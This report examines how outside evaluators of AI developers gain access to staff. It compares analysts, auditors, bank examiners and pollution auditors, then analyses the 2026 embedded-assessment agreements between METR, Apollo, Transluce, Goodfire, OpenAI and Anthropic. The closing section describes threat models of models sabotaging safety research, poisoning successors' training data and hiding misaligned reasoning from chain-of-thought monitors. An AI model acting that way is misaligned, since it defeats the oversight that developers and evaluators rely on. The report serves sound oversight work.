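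Some pressure comes from inside the broker. In the survey, 24 per cent of analysts said their own research managers had pushed them to raise a recommendation, and 15 per cent to lower one. For earnings forecasts, the balance was reversed, with 17 per cent reporting pressure to go higher and 24 per cent to go lower. Cen and colleagues found the same combination of favourable recommendations and beatable forecasts among early questioners. An analyst might therefore produce it to satisfy her employer even if no company had threatened her access. Ke and Yu found that the benefits of the high-to-low pattern were no weaker at brokers without an investment banking business. The wish to win banking clients therefore cannot be the only motive, although these brokers still had trading commissions to earn.

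Rules can change which favours a company can offer. After Regulation FD took effect, Chen and Matsumoto could no longer detect that favourable analysts had better information, but Mayew found that these analysts still got more chances to speak on conference calls. This remaining favouritism is easier to see because the calls are recorded. Ke and Yu's data end before the rule, so they cannot show whether analysts still gained from the high-to-low pattern afterwards.

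## How far do findings about analysts apply to auditors and inspectors?

Assessing an AI developer is more like auditing a company than analysing its stock, so the finance results apply only in part. They probably understate how much an assessor can learn from staff and overstate how much of that will reach the assessor's report undistorted.

### Analysts and auditors compared

| | Sell-side analyst | Auditor or inspector |
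|---|---|---|
| What she judges | A number, usually earnings per share | Whether accounts, controls or safety measures are sound |
| When the truth comes out | Within months, for every forecast | Often late or never |
| Others doing the same job | Often many | Usually none |
| Who pays her | Her broker | Often the company she examines |
| What the company gains by misleading her | A higher share price, or a target it can beat | A clean report, and sometimes permission to keep operating |
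| Whether she can demand proof | No | Usually |

Listed companies publish detailed accounts, so a manager can add only a little to what a good analyst already knows. Regulation FD also restricts what managers can tell analysts in private, so the 5 per cent gain in accuracy after investor conferences reflects only what managers could still legally say. An auditor of internal controls has much less public information, and staff can tell her things in confidence that the company would never publish. Because she knows less to begin with, she learns more from an equally noisy answer.

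An auditor can also check what she is told. If a division head says that orders look strong, she can ask to see the order book, which an analyst can't do. If the company withholds it, she can refuse to give a clean opinion.

Misleading answers are more dangerous to an auditor, however, because she may never discover them. An analyst sees the company's results every quarter. If a manager's hints have a constant bias and random noise of about 1 cent, the analyst can use twelve quarters of results to estimate the bias to within about 0.3 cents and subtract it. An auditor who heard three years ago that a control was strong often has no result to compare with that statement. Managers know this, so they have less reason to fear that misleading an auditor will damage their credibility.

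Readers of an audit also have less protection than readers of analysts' forecasts. If one of 20 analysts softens her forecast to please a company, readers can see that it differs from the other 19, but they usually have only one audit report. The company may also gain more from a favourable audit than from a favourable forecast, and it often pays the auditor. The accounting researcher Gimbar points out in Insight Magazine that management pays the auditor of a US listed company, although the auditor works for investors.

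Like auditors, AI assessors judge controls whose quality may never become clear. They also generally need the company's goodwill to get access, as analysts do. Their limited power to demand proof is a serious handicap, because it can leave them relying on staff's answers alone, which financial auditors are not supposed to do.

### Why an answer is not enough

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of US listed companies. Its evidence standard, *AS 1105*, lets auditors question staff throughout an audit, in writing or informally, but states that questioning "by itself, does not provide sufficient audit evidence" to conclude that a control works.

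In the monitoring example, the engineer's remark about the batch tool is an answer to an inquiry, and the standard would require more evidence than that. The assessor could also watch the monitoring team at work, but according to the standard, observation covers only one moment and may change how people behave. Sending a test request through the tool is better, because evidence that auditors obtain directly is generally more reliable.

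Auditors must also test whether the company's information is complete, or test the controls meant to keep it complete. An assessor who sampled from the monitor's own log would wrongly conclude that the monitor had read every session, because sessions from the batch tool never enter the log.

According to the PCAOB, collecting more evidence of the same type cannot make up for its poor quality. Similarly, extra interviews cannot remove an error that colleagues share. If two sources conflict, the auditor has to do whatever further work is needed to resolve the conflict, and averaging them, as the assessor in the earlier model did, would not be enough.

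These rules reflect professional judgement, not measurements of how often staff mislead auditors. Auditors sometimes break them. The SEC's 2022 statement *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection* lists relying only on inquiries among the failings in auditors' work on fraud risks. *The Effects of an Auditor's Communication Mode and Professional Tone* (Saiewitz, 2014) cites interviews in which Trompeter and Wright asked 36 auditors how they deal with unexpected figures. 86 per cent said they first ask the client for an explanation, and 31 per cent did not mention looking for evidence to corroborate it.

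### Questions that auditors avoid asking

Auditors who have access to staff may not use it. Bradley Bennett and Richard Hatfield published an experiment in 2013 in which graduate students with experience in public accounting played junior auditors. The students had to resolve differences between a company's records and what its customers said they owed. An actor played the company's controller, its senior accountant, who had information the students might need, and they could choose whether to ask for it.

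The International Federation of Accountants' summary *The Impact of the Social Mismatch between Young Staff Auditors* reports that 83 per cent of students went to see a controller who was about their own age and had similar experience, but only 35 per cent went to see one who was older and more experienced. It made no difference whether the older controller tried to intimidate them. When students could email him instead of meeting him, 69 per cent asked for more evidence.

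The students who avoided asking collected less evidence and reached worse conclusions. They also tended to write up their work vaguely, so a supervisor would have struggled to notice what was missing. So if a report lists the staff an assessor could interview, readers still learn little about how many difficult questions she asked.

The experiment used students and a single task, and experienced AI evaluators may be less shy. But the awkwardness was realistic. Bennett and Hatfield also surveyed junior auditors, and all of them had been in a meeting where the client seemed annoyed at being interrupted.

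People may volunteer less than they would reveal if asked, so an auditor who avoids a question can miss information. Saiewitz describes an experiment by Kaplan and colleagues in which managers were more willing to report a fraud when an auditor asked whether they knew of any. The experiment measured what managers said they would do, and fewer might speak up in practice.

### How a request changes the answer

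The way an auditor asks a question may also affect the answer. In Saiewitz's own experiment, 183 experienced business professionals played a manager at a company whose product might be losing its market. They received nine facts suggesting that the company's inventory of the product had lost value and nine suggesting that it had not. A junior auditor then asked about competing products and possible losses by email, audio recording or video, in either more or less professional wording. All participants answered in writing and could consult the facts as they wrote.

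Saiewitz counted the unfavourable facts in each answer and subtracted the favourable ones. The average was −0.45 after an email, 0.14 after a video and 0.52 after a sound recording. It was 0.32 after a professionally worded request and −0.16 after a less professional one.

These differences are small, at most about one fact out of 18. The difference between email and the recording is statistically clear. The other two, between email and video and between the two tones, pass the usual significance threshold only because Saiewitz used one-sided tests, which test for an effect only in the direction he predicted. Saiewitz and Kida (2017) published a version of the study under the same title.

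Incomplete answers were a larger problem than slanted ones. On average, participants mentioned only 2.15 of the nine unfavourable facts, although the auditor had told them what he was worried about. They mentioned about as few favourable facts (2.08). An answer could therefore be balanced and still leave out most of what the auditor needed. The experiment did not allow follow-up questions, which an auditor could ask in a real interview.

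Participants also needed little inducement to take the company's side. They had no money at stake, and the instructions said only that management wanted to report income as high as possible without getting a qualified audit opinion. Even so, 42 per cent tried to persuade the auditor that there was no problem. When the auditors later proposed reducing the value of the stock by $18 million, participants who had given more favourable answers were less willing to agree. Saiewitz suggests that people accept an argument more readily if they have already made part of it. But participants who thought the stock was sound would also have given favourable answers and then opposed the reduction.

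In a later survey, *Email versus In-Person Audit Inquiry*, clients said they could word their answers more carefully by email and expected an auditor to challenge an aggressive answer sooner in person. Courtesy and clarity may also help, since auditors who showed both got fuller and quicker cooperation in two experiments with more than 100 finance professionals, described by the American Accounting Association.

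Email made junior auditors more willing to ask questions, but it seems to have made managers' answers more favourable to the company. An assessor could therefore request lists and figures in writing, and send experienced interviewers to discuss anything the company is reluctant to explain.

### Examiners who work inside banks

Bank supervision is the closest established parallel to an embedded evaluator, and Anthropic has compared its scheme for outside evaluators with it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises the largest US commercial banks, has stationed teams of examiners inside many of them. In 2013 it invited current and former supervisors from Australia, Canada and Singapore to review its methods. Their report, *An International Review of OCC's Supervision of Large and Midsize Institutions* (OCC, 2013), found that working inside a bank gave examiners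 easier access to managers and information systems.

Examiners at large banks did find problems. The number of unresolved matters they had told these banks to fix had been rising since 2005, which could mean that examiners were finding more or that banks were fixing fewer. The reviewers urged the OCC to follow up more thoroughly.

They were more worried about what examiners might miss. An examiner who spends years at one bank has little to compare its controls with and may assume they are adequate. She may also grow stale or become too familiar with its middle managers. An evaluator who has worked inside only one AI developer could likewise mistake weak monitoring for normal practice, even if she has no wish to please anyone.

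Examiners do not always report everything they know, either. OCC staff told the reviewers that some examiners hesitated to lower a bank's rating because certain downgrades automatically led to restrictions on the bank. Even an examiner with perfect access could hesitate for this reason.

The reviewers recommended moving most resident examiners into shared OCC offices and regularly rotating all examination staff between banks. They were experienced supervisors, but they relied on documents and about a week of meetings, and they acknowledged that they had not analysed any area in depth. They came from countries whose large banks had survived the financial crisis well, but those countries differ from the United States in many other ways. Their report therefore does not establish that resident examiners miss more problems than visiting ones.

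The OCC accepted part of this advice. Its *Summary of Responses to Peer Review Recommendations* (2014) set out a plan to move large-bank examiners to another large bank every five years in cities that had several. But *Analysis of Implementation of 2013 OCC Bank Supervision Peer Review Project* (OCC, 2016), by a similar team, reported that most examiners assigned to individual large banks still worked inside them. The new rotation policy let staff change jobs within a bank's team but did not ensure that they moved between banks. The reviewers again warned of complacency and a loss of scepticism.

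It gave more praise to the OCC's growing group of lead experts, who compare risks across banks and work from the OCC's own offices. AI assessors could divide the work in the same way, with some working inside each developer and others comparing findings across developers.

Rotation also has drawbacks. Each new examiner has to learn how the bank works, and banks told the 2013 reviewers that changing lead examiners can be disruptive. The reviewers therefore advised the OCC to stagger the moves. According to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*, the Federal Reserve and the OCC had five-year rotation policies for the staff who manage a bank's supervision, but the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) did not require its equivalent staff to rotate.

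Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) noted in 2020 that some academic researchers consider capture a possible factor in the 2007–2009 financial crisis. Rotating examiners makes capture less likely, but it does not show others what influenced an examiner. GAO's *Big Bank Regulators at Risk of Influence* (2019) found that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency did not require its examiners to record key discussions with bankers that could affect whether the agency took action against a bank. With a record, a colleague could check whether an examiner changed her mind because of new evidence or merely because a banker was persuasive.

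### The same visits with different incentives

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much an auditor's incentives can matter when her access stays the same. Factories with a high potential for pollution had to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year to measure their pollution. The system already had two safeguards on paper. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar firms that filed false reports.

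Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years, randomly assigning about half of 473 plants to it. The researchers chose each of these plants' auditors at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

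The researchers sent the same kind of engineers to a sample of the other plants to see how auditors behaved under the old system. The engineers found that 56 per cent of readings there were within the legal limits, but the auditors had reported that almost 85 per cent were, so about 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. For soot and dust from boilers, 73 per cent of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, between 75 and 100 per cent of it, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers' readings.

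The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants in the new system, so a switch to more honest auditors could not explain the change. The plants in the new system also polluted less, presumably because they expected the regulator to see more truthful reports. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions.

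Auditors in both groups made the same kind of visits and were supposed to use the same methods, so better access does not explain the improvement. But Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and, later, bonuses as a package, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of who appoints and pays the auditor, as they acknowledge.

The size of the fee may also have mattered. Plants under the old system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost around 40,000 at the textile plants that made up most of the sample. Some auditors had probably taken no readings for at least some pollutants. The new fee averaged 45,000 rupees, which covered the work. Auditors who can't afford to use their access are a different problem from auditors who use it and lie, though both can report the same false number.

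Two comparisons give some clues about the separate parts. Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped when the bonuses began, which suggests that rewarding accuracy helped. Auditors also seem to have become more accurate at plants under the old system after engineers recently checked one of their readings there. These comparisons are weaker than the main result because the researchers did not randomise when the bonuses started or separately test the effect of checks.

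The experiment suggests that giving an AI assessor more access to staff will do little to improve her published findings if she can't afford to use it or fears losing the next contract. Developers' staff may tell her about a gap in monitoring, but she still has to decide whether to investigate and report it. Appointing her independently and paying her enough would remove reasons to give a convenient judgement, but wouldn't guarantee that she judges correctly.

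An AI assessor's work would be harder to check than the pollution readings in Gujarat, which engineers repeated. A second assessor could repeat a count of monitored sessions, but could not use this method to check the wider judgement of whether the monitor would stop a dangerous model. Bonuses for accuracy would therefore suit only the narrower questions, and might lead assessors to spend too much time on them.

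## Why do AI auditors ask for access to staff, and what do developers grant?

In 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, that it had given outside assessors early and near-final versions of its o3 model to test. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were also letting evaluators work in their offices and talk to some of their staff. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with a team from METR as they would with colleagues, while OpenAI decides which employees Apollo Research may meet.

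### The case for talking to staff

Evaluators want to talk to staff mainly because employees can tell them what they have overlooked. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says employees "help you find your blind spots". Korbak, Wang and Balesni similarly argue in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, written the week after OpenAI dismissed them, that safety staff see risks before anyone else and need close contact with outside experts to work out how to address them.

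In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gives a different reason for letting evaluators in. It says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it shows the information to evaluators, who publish their conclusions. Documents alone could be enough for that, but Anthropic also wants evaluators to understand its systems almost as well as it does. To do so, they need to talk to staff, because much of what a company knows is not in its documents.

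Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, all of which include staff interviews. They regard the lowest level as the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. They recommend that the most advanced developers move soon to the second level, which includes a wider range of interviews. Auditors can mainly vouch for a particular system at the lowest level, and can judge risks across the whole organisation at the second. At the fourth, they could rule out any serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say the top two levels are not yet feasible.

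These claims come from studying current AI assessments and audits in other industries. Nobody has compared the accuracy of auditors' conclusions at different levels. Brundage and colleagues want developers, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for independent checks on the quality of audits, which could supply some of the missing evidence. Interviews may also matter less at the highest levels, because an auditor who wants to rule out deception can't rely heavily on employees who may be deceiving her or may have been deceived by the company themselves.

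A different scale of access interprets a European rule. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, without specifying what that means. In their paper on dangerous capabilities, Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

| Level | What evaluators get | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions to the model and minimal information | A minor update or a low-risk model |
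| AL2 | A limited view of the model's internals and substantial information | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | Full access to the internals and comprehensive information | A release decision that depends on the results |

Staff could supply much of the information that the scale calls for, such as internal test results and details of safeguards. Charnock and colleagues argue that this information exposes blind spots and helps evaluators avoid false reassurance and false alarms. Their most direct evidence is research in which evaluators who could see a model's internal activity tested it more effectively than those who could only query it. That research concerns access to models, so it doesn't show that evaluators who can question engineers will also do better.

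The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, which sets minimum conditions for external evaluations, requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", according to Charnock and colleagues. Tying access to the question works well when the question is clear, such as whether a model can help someone make a weapon. But it assumes that people can judge in advance what access will be sufficient, which is difficult if the evaluator needs to talk to staff to find out which questions to ask.

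METR wants more than these minimum conditions. In October 2026 it proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. For experiments on unreleased models, METR asks for access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

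Employees' access is a useful benchmark for auditors' access, because a developer cannot easily argue that an evaluator needs much less than its own researchers do for the same work. Auditors who request private interviews assume that employees speak more frankly when no manager is listening. This is plausible, since employees have reasons to fear retaliation, but no one has measured how much more they would reveal.

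### Secrets, staff time and delays

Developers worry that evaluators will take trade secrets to rivals. Charnock and colleagues think a leak is unlikely, but they warn that evaluators who work with several companies could pass on knowledge without meaning to. METR, for example, has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI.

Other industries protect secrets with confidentiality agreements, on-site reading rooms, escorts and records of which files a visitor opened. OpenAI used some of these precautions in a pilot review of its internal monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could talk to some technical staff, but they were accompanied on site and used devices that never left the premises.

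Such precautions protect files better than conversations, because an evaluator will remember what an engineer told her even after she returns the laptop. An escort might also discourage an employee from speaking freely. Developers could insist that nobody assess two rivals within, say, a year, but few people are qualified to do the work, and this rule would limit how many developers each of them could assess. It would also prevent evaluators from comparing developers, and the reviewers of US bank supervision considered such comparisons an important protection against complacency.

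A person familiar with past dealings between evaluators and developers told Reuters that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can be relevant to a model's risks. For instance, the way a developer rewards a model in training may explain why the model hides its mistakes. Brundage and colleagues suggest sharing the most sensitive material with only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Fewer people could then leak the material, and the assessment could still take it into account.

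Access also takes up employees' time. If an evaluator holds thirty one-hour interviews and employees spend an hour preparing for each, the total is 60 hours, which is very little for a company with thousands of staff. If half the interviews are with the same three engineers, each of them loses ten hours, perhaps just before a release. That is inconvenient but hardly a good reason to refuse. Supporting a team that stays for months takes more of their time, and Charnock and colleagues note that the security precautions also need staff.

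They suggest using standard terms to shorten negotiations and appointing one employee as a liaison. A liaison saves time but can influence whom the evaluator meets if every interview request goes through her, so evaluators should be able to contact other employees directly.

The objection about delays is more serious for tests of a new model than for interviews. Charnock and colleagues warn that long evaluations, such as those of more than 20 business days, could disrupt a release schedule. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues would reserve the deepest access for models much more capable than their predecessors.

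Auditors can conduct many interviews outside the run-up to a release. Brundage and colleagues propose examining matters that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, at regular intervals, with extra reviews after a major release or incident. An auditor who already knows the staff could then check a new model more quickly. Finding a serious fault might still delay the release, but preventing the release of a dangerous model is one of the main purposes of assessing it beforehand.

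### Evaluators who grow close to the company

Evaluators can lose their independence through friendship, money or the hope of a job. Brundage and colleagues recommend that evaluators disclose financial ties and observe a cooling-off period when moving between a developer and an auditor. They also want standard terms, to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. Anthropic says that its evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. OpenAI's November announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols.

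Evaluators do sometimes go to work for developers. Mikita Balesni, one of the three dismissed employees, was a founding member of Apollo Research before he joined OpenAI. His move doesn't suggest that he or Apollo did anything wrong, and someone who has worked on both sides may ask better questions. But an evaluator who would like to work for a developer has a reason not to annoy its managers.

Goodfire's agreement with OpenAI shows how hard it can be to distinguish an assessor from a contractor. Goodfire studies the inner workings of AI models, and it will help OpenAI monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour. OpenAI says Goodfire's findings are primarily for its own researchers. In his newsletter, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz compares this to contract work and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned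 it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the arrangement gives readers less reason to treat Goodfire's findings as an independent check.

Short visits give evaluators less time to befriend staff, but also less time to learn how the company works. It is unclear how long an evaluator can stay before friendships with staff affect her judgment. Rotating evaluators can help with this, but Anthropic and OpenAI would still choose their own evaluators, whereas factories in the Gujarat experiment could no longer choose their auditors.

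### The agreements of 2026

Political pressure helped bring about the new agreements. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House agreement to have independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic announced METR's access on 15 October. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave.

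Brundage and colleagues point out that developers usually grant access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. This time, the evaluators have published more than usual. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* summarises Apollo's terms. Dashes in the table mark unclear terms.

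| Agreement | Duration | Who chooses the interviewees | What is off limits | Payment | Publication and redaction | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | – | No approved list known; Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | – | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly | CNA; UA.News |
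| Accenture at Anthropic | – | – | – | – | More limited rights than METR's | CNA |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months | OpenAI; Apollo may suggest people | Matters outside the agreed claims, models and periods; OpenAI may withhold more for security, intellectual property or technical reasons | – | Apollo publishes its own conclusions; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential evidence | UA.News; thezvi |
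| METR at OpenAI | – | – | In the first phase, training runs other than the one selected | – | – | thezvi |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | OpenAI | Models and records that OpenAI has not approved | None; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace | Transluce has editorial control; OpenAI may request redactions; no published results on internal-only models | Transluce; Mother Jones |
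| Goodfire at OpenAI | – | – | – | – | Goodfire will publish findings as the work progresses | thezvi |

### Who may talk to whom

METR's six-person team at Anthropic has company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic excludes some topics, including customer data, legal advice and model architecture. Customer data and legal advice probably matter least to most model assessments. Model architecture could matter more, because a model's design may affect how much its written reasoning reveals about what it is doing.

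The size of the team is a more practical limit. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. If each of them interviewed four employees a week, they would need almost ten months to speak once to everyone at a company of 1,000. They don't need to speak to everyone, but even with open access they have to choose whom to interview.

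Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for external evaluators. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and may publish without permission, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. METR is in the highest tier, with similar publication rights and employee-like access. Anthropic gives no other evaluator this much access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is to work on testing models and checking whether they behave as intended, but the partnership is at an early stage.

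OpenAI controls conversations more tightly. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will examine whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. OpenAI chooses which employees the team may question. If anyone else approaches the team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

In the monitoring example, OpenAI's list would probably include the head of the monitoring team but omit the engineer who uses the batch tool. She could still mention the tool over lunch, but the evaluator would then have to involve the company before asking how it worked, and she might decide not to say more. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list, but an evaluator has to know that the right person exists before asking for her. Reading staff discussions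 on Slack, the company's messaging system, would help, but Von Arx says that none of the four assessors can do so.

Von Arx also says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees at all. These are probably Apollo and Transluce, because OpenAI's descriptions of their work mention researchers who can provide context, while its descriptions of METR's and Goodfire's work, as Mowshowitz quotes them, do not. However, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a general statement by OpenAI that lists discussions with researchers and engineers among the resources assessors receive, depending on what each evaluation needs, so METR and Goodfire may get some conversations too.

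### Apollo's attestation rule

Apollo may publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI's announcement lists "Employee discussions and attestation" among its general protocols, so the rule may apply to the other assessors too.

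Suppose the engineer is on the approved list and tells Apollo that the monitor does not cover her tool. If Apollo can test this itself, it no longer has to rely on her statement. If it can't, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI confirms it, Apollo can publish. But someone at OpenAI may rely on the outdated document and decline in good faith to confirm it.

The rule has advantages, because employees can be wrong, and an evaluator who publishes a misunderstood remark could embarrass the employee and mislead readers. Auditing standards also require more than an employee's answer. An attestation makes the company publicly responsible for the statement, but it comes from the same company, so the statement is still not independently verified.

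When Apollo requests an attestation, it also reveals to OpenAI what it has heard. If only two people know about the exemption, managers can easily guess who mentioned it. An employee who expects this may keep quiet, even if Apollo never names her.

OpenAI can also attest more readily to favourable facts than to unfavourable ones. Suppose Apollo hears 20 facts that it cannot establish by itself, half of them favourable to OpenAI. If OpenAI attests to nine favourable facts and five unfavourable ones, almost two thirds of the facts that Apollo can publish will be favourable. Apollo's right to report refusals reduces this bias. Readers who learn that OpenAI declined six times may reasonably suspect that most of the missing facts were unfavourable, though they won't know how serious those facts were.

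Apollo therefore has good reason to use conversations mainly as leads. With access to monitoring systems, training data and flagged behaviour, it should be able to establish some facts without an attestation. The rule will matter most for facts that leave few records, such as why managers granted an exemption or whether anyone objected.

### What evaluators may publish

Publication rights have varied even among METR's agreements. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that the four developers it covered had no right to approve its publication. The terms were tighter when METR and Redwood investigated the attack on Hugging Face in the summer. METR's August report (2026) states that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but that OpenAI could redact any other non-public information.

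The pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring was even more restrictive. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether a subject was missing because it was unimportant, because it hadn't been examined, or because OpenAI had removed it.

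Anthropic's October agreement with METR is much better in this respect. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published, but a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had become more open. METR can now explain the nature of a redaction and dispute it publicly without revealing the redacted information. METR also says its report will describe the scope and limits of its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

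OpenAI's November terms are also more open than those of its summer pilot. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction from Apollo simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce will report which access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its results, and will use AEF-1 to document its working conditions. These disclosures help readers judge how much confidence to place in the conclusions, though readers still can't check the hidden evidence.

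Transluce will work with at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models. If an unreleased model deceived its users more often than the released ones, the public would not learn this from Transluce's report. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety at the company, will receive the complete report. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee, although the committee is not an outside regulator.

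### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". He was responding to a similar promise by Anthropic. Critics say the November agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz cites the short pilots, restricted conversations and lack of Slack access, and adds that none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Mother Jones makes similar criticisms and discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

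Balesni recalls that, in his last week at OpenAI, external auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already made a public commitment, and nobody had a good answer. His dismissal gives him a reason to be critical, but Transluce, which has just agreed to work with OpenAI, also says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

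OpenAI acknowledges that METR's first assessment is narrower than METR had proposed. METR wanted a broad survey of misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what developers intend). Instead, it will examine only OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run.

OpenAI says in its defence that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on assurances to outsiders, says assessors are getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for checking important safety claims. OpenAI also presents the programme as part of its commitments under the White House agreement. Mowshowitz finds that plausible and welcomes the work, but does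 not think it fulfils Altman's pledge.

On the published terms, the critics are right about the pledge. An employee studying whether models undermine their controls could normally question a colleague without permission and use the company's messaging system. The lack of a standard is a weak explanation for the gap, because Anthropic had none either when it announced much broader access for METR a month earlier. However, this compares only what the two companies have promised, and METR's access may be narrower in practice.

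OpenAI plans a second assessment by Transluce in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks. It would cover more models and include information about how test results influence decisions to release a model, but the parties have not settled the details. This second round will show whether OpenAI meant the November agreements as a first step.

Apollo and OpenAI already show signs of disagreement about the current round. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. This could leave Apollo unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether the safeguards would detect it. Apollo may mean the limits it accepted in November, so the report does not establish that OpenAI has changed the terms since then.

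## What have evaluators learned from AI developers' staff, and how reliable was it?

The embedded assessments of late 2026 have just begun, but METR has been questioning developers' staff since 2025. It has corrected several mistakes through follow-up questions and return visits, including one of Anthropic's. Employees' impressions of how much AI helps them have been much harder to use.

### A wrong answer and its correction

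In a 2025 report, Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that help cause a later catastrophe. A model might, for example, weaken safety research or poison its successors' training data. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low but disputed parts of the argument.

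METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its assessment depended on, and asked the company to confirm or reject each one with a brief explanation. METR had recently tried this with OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. What happened with Anthropic's answers suggests treating that confidence with some caution.

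One assumption concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. Developers monitor it for signs of bad intentions. But if training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out without giving them up. Anthropic first replied that its training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found the pressure may not have been negligible. It revised parts of its report and later published information about the problem when it released another model.

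METR used the corrected answer in its own argument. It thought that Opus 4 might have learned to keep misaligned reasoning out of its chain of thought, and that training pressure made this more likely. This disagreement slightly reduced METR's confidence in Anthropic's conclusion.

Nothing suggests that anyone lied. Whoever answered first had probably not looked closely, like the policy team in the monitoring example. METR's second question worked because Anthropic had to check before it could answer. METR received some follow-up answers in writing and others in calls, and its review does not specify how it received this one. The case therefore supports asking follow-up questions, though not necessarily in conversation.

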